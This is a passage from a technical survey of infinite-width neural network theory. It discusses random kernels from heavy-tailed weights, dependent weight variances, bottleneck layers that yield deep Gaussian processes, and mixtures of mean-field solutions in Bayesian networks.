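Their proof shows that the part of the kernel from the output weights stays at its initial value during training. The argument fails for the part from the hidden weights, because the gradients with respect to those weights contain the output weights, some of which are extremely large. Whether that part also stays at its initial value is an open question, so nobody has yet proved that the trained network is equivalent to kernel regression with a random kernel. *Deep Stable neural networks* describes the 2022 result as such an equivalence, but Favaro and colleagues list the equivalence among the open problems.

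They expect the analysis to extend to deep networks whose layers widen one after another, and consider the case where all layers widen together more difficult. If the kernel does stay constant during training, the training can be described as kernel regression with a kernel drawn at random once, at initialization.

### Weights that share a random variance

Weights can also stay influential because they depend on one another. Lee, Ayed and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, gave each neuron $n$ a random variance $\lambda_n$ that applies to all its outgoing weights. The kernel after the layer is then

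$$K(x,x')=\sum_{n=1}^N\lambda_n\,\varphi(h_n(x))\,\varphi(h_n(x')),$$

where $h_n(x)$ is the neuron's preactivation. With $\lambda_n=1/N$ this is the ordinary CK. Lee and colleagues require only that the sum of the $\lambda_n$ converges in distribution as the network widens. The kernel is deterministic at infinite width if this sum consists of many tiny variances, and random if single variances stay above zero.

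For one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, they compared several choices that look similar at first sight:

| Distribution of $\lambda_n$ | Kernel at infinite width | Neurons that stay important |
|---|---|---|
| Always $2/N$ | Deterministic | None |
| Inverse gamma, mean $2/N$ | Deterministic | None |
| 1 with probability $2/N$, otherwise 0 | Random | A Poisson number, 2 on average |
| Beta with parameters $1/N$ and $1/2$ | Random | Infinitely many, with rapidly falling weights |
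| Squared half-Cauchy variable times $\pi^2/N^2$ | Random, heavy-tailed | Infinitely many, with slowly falling weights |

The expected sum of the variances tends to 2 in the first four rows, so it does not determine whether the kernel concentrates. A heavy tail alone does not prevent concentration. The inverse gamma distribution in the table has a heavy tail, but the largest of its $N$ variances is only of order $1/\sqrt N$.

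For an input whose preactivations have variance 1, the kernel has mean 1 in both the first and the third row. Its variance is $5/N$ in the first row, where every $\lambda_n$ is $2/N$, but $3-1/N$ in the third, where a random few of them are 1. With probability $e^{-2}$, or about 14 percent, the infinitely wide network in the third row has no active neuron and outputs zero everywhere.

The limit is then a mixture of Gaussian processes: one draws a kernel from its limiting distribution, then draws the network's function from the Gaussian process with that kernel. The network's outputs depend on one another because they share the same random kernel, whereas in the usual limit they become independent. Lee and colleagues also proved that removing any fixed fraction of the neurons, those with the smallest $\lambda_n$, changes the output by an amount that vanishes as the network widens. These theorems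 concern random networks before training. For trained networks, Lee and colleagues offer experiments but no limit theorem.

### A narrow layer between wide ones

A single narrow layer, called a bottleneck, is enough to keep the kernel random. Suppose the bottleneck has $B$ ReLU neurons and all other layers are infinitely wide. With weight variance $2/B$ after the bottleneck, the calculation for deep ReLU networks applies to this one layer, and shows that the layer multiplies the diagonal entry of the kernel by a random factor with mean 1 and variance $5/B$. With $B=10$, the standard deviation of this entry is 71 percent of its mean, even though the other layers are infinitely wide.

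The wide layers that follow cannot average this factor away, because all their neurons receive the same bottleneck activations. The network's outputs are therefore also dependent. In this example, the squares of two different outputs have correlation $5/(2B+15)$, which is about 0.14 for $B=10$.

Agrawal, Papamarkou and Hinkle (2020) proved in *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes* that the untrained network tends to a composition of Gaussian processes. Each stretch of wide layers becomes a Gaussian process whose random outputs are the inputs of the next. Given the values in the last bottleneck, the output is Gaussian.

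If the neurons have random biases with variance $\sigma_b^2$, each wide ReLU layer after the bottleneck changes a diagonal kernel entry $q$ into $\sigma_b^2+\chi q$. In the ordered phase ($\chi<1$), repeating this step leads to the same value from any starting point, so the bottleneck's influence disappears after many layers. In the chaotic phase ($\chi>1$), the contributions from the starting value and the biases grow at the same rate, so the random factor persists.

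Agrawal and colleagues found a transition of this kind. Where the dependence between outputs persists, an infinitely deep network still distinguishes between inputs, unlike an infinitely deep ReLU network without a bottleneck. On three small datasets, narrowing one layer also made the observed data more probable under the Gaussian-process model. Their results do not cover training by gradient descent.

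### Several solutions of the mean-field equations

In the cases so far, the randomness comes from the initial weights. It can also arise when the mean-field equations have more than one solution. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe this for Bayesian networks with mean-field scaling. The posterior is proportional to the prior times $e^{-N\beta\,\text{loss}}$, so the weight of the data grows with the width. If $\nu$ stands for the distributions of neurons in all layers, its posterior probability is roughly

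$$e^{-N F(\nu)},\qquad F(\nu)=\beta\,\mathrm{loss}(\nu)+\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\text{prior}),$$

up to a constant factor. The second term is the relative entropy, which measures how far the neurons have moved from the prior.

If a single $\nu$ minimizes the free energy $F$, the posterior concentrates on it as $N\to\infty$, and all kernels become deterministic. But if several solutions have exactly the same minimal value, the factor $e^{-NF}$ weights them equally, and more than one can keep a positive probability. Vaintrob and Hänni show that the limit is then a mixture of these solutions, with each network belonging to one of them. Within a solution, any fixed number of neurons are asymptotically independent and the kernels are deterministic. The proportions of the mixture might keep changing with the width, so the result guarantees convergence only along suitable sequences of widths. Their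 proof is a sketch and keeps depth, input dimension and data fixed.

For the squared loss, such mixtures require at least two hidden layers. With one hidden layer, the loss is convex in the distribution of neurons and the relative entropy is strictly convex, so $F$ has at most one minimizer. In deeper networks, the neurons of one layer determine the kernel for the next, so this argument no longer applies, and symmetry can produce ties. If exchanging two input coordinates leaves the training set unchanged, any solution that relies mainly on one coordinate has a counterpart with the same free energy that relies mainly on the other.

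Unlike ordinary finite-width noise, a mixture should make the kernels of separately sampled networks form clusters that become narrower as $N$ grows but stay the same distance apart. The average kernel over all networks may then be one that no network has, so a theory must describe each cluster separately. If the free-energy barrier between the clusters is proportional to $N$, a network that samples the posterior through noisy training should also stay in its cluster for a time that grows exponentially with $N$.

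Ordinary gradient descent need not sample the posterior, and Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that it does. Chizat and Bach showed that gradient flow in an infinitely wide two-layer network follows a unique path from a given starting distribution.

Exact statements about learning are possible even if there is a mixture of solutions. Vaintrob and Hänni prove their bounds for each solution separately, with constants that hold for all of them, and then average over the mixture. This shows that, for inputs with coordinates $\pm1$ and fixed depth, the infinitely wide Bayesian network learns a target from a number of samples polynomial in $D$ exactly when some network of polynomial width can represent the target with vanishing error.
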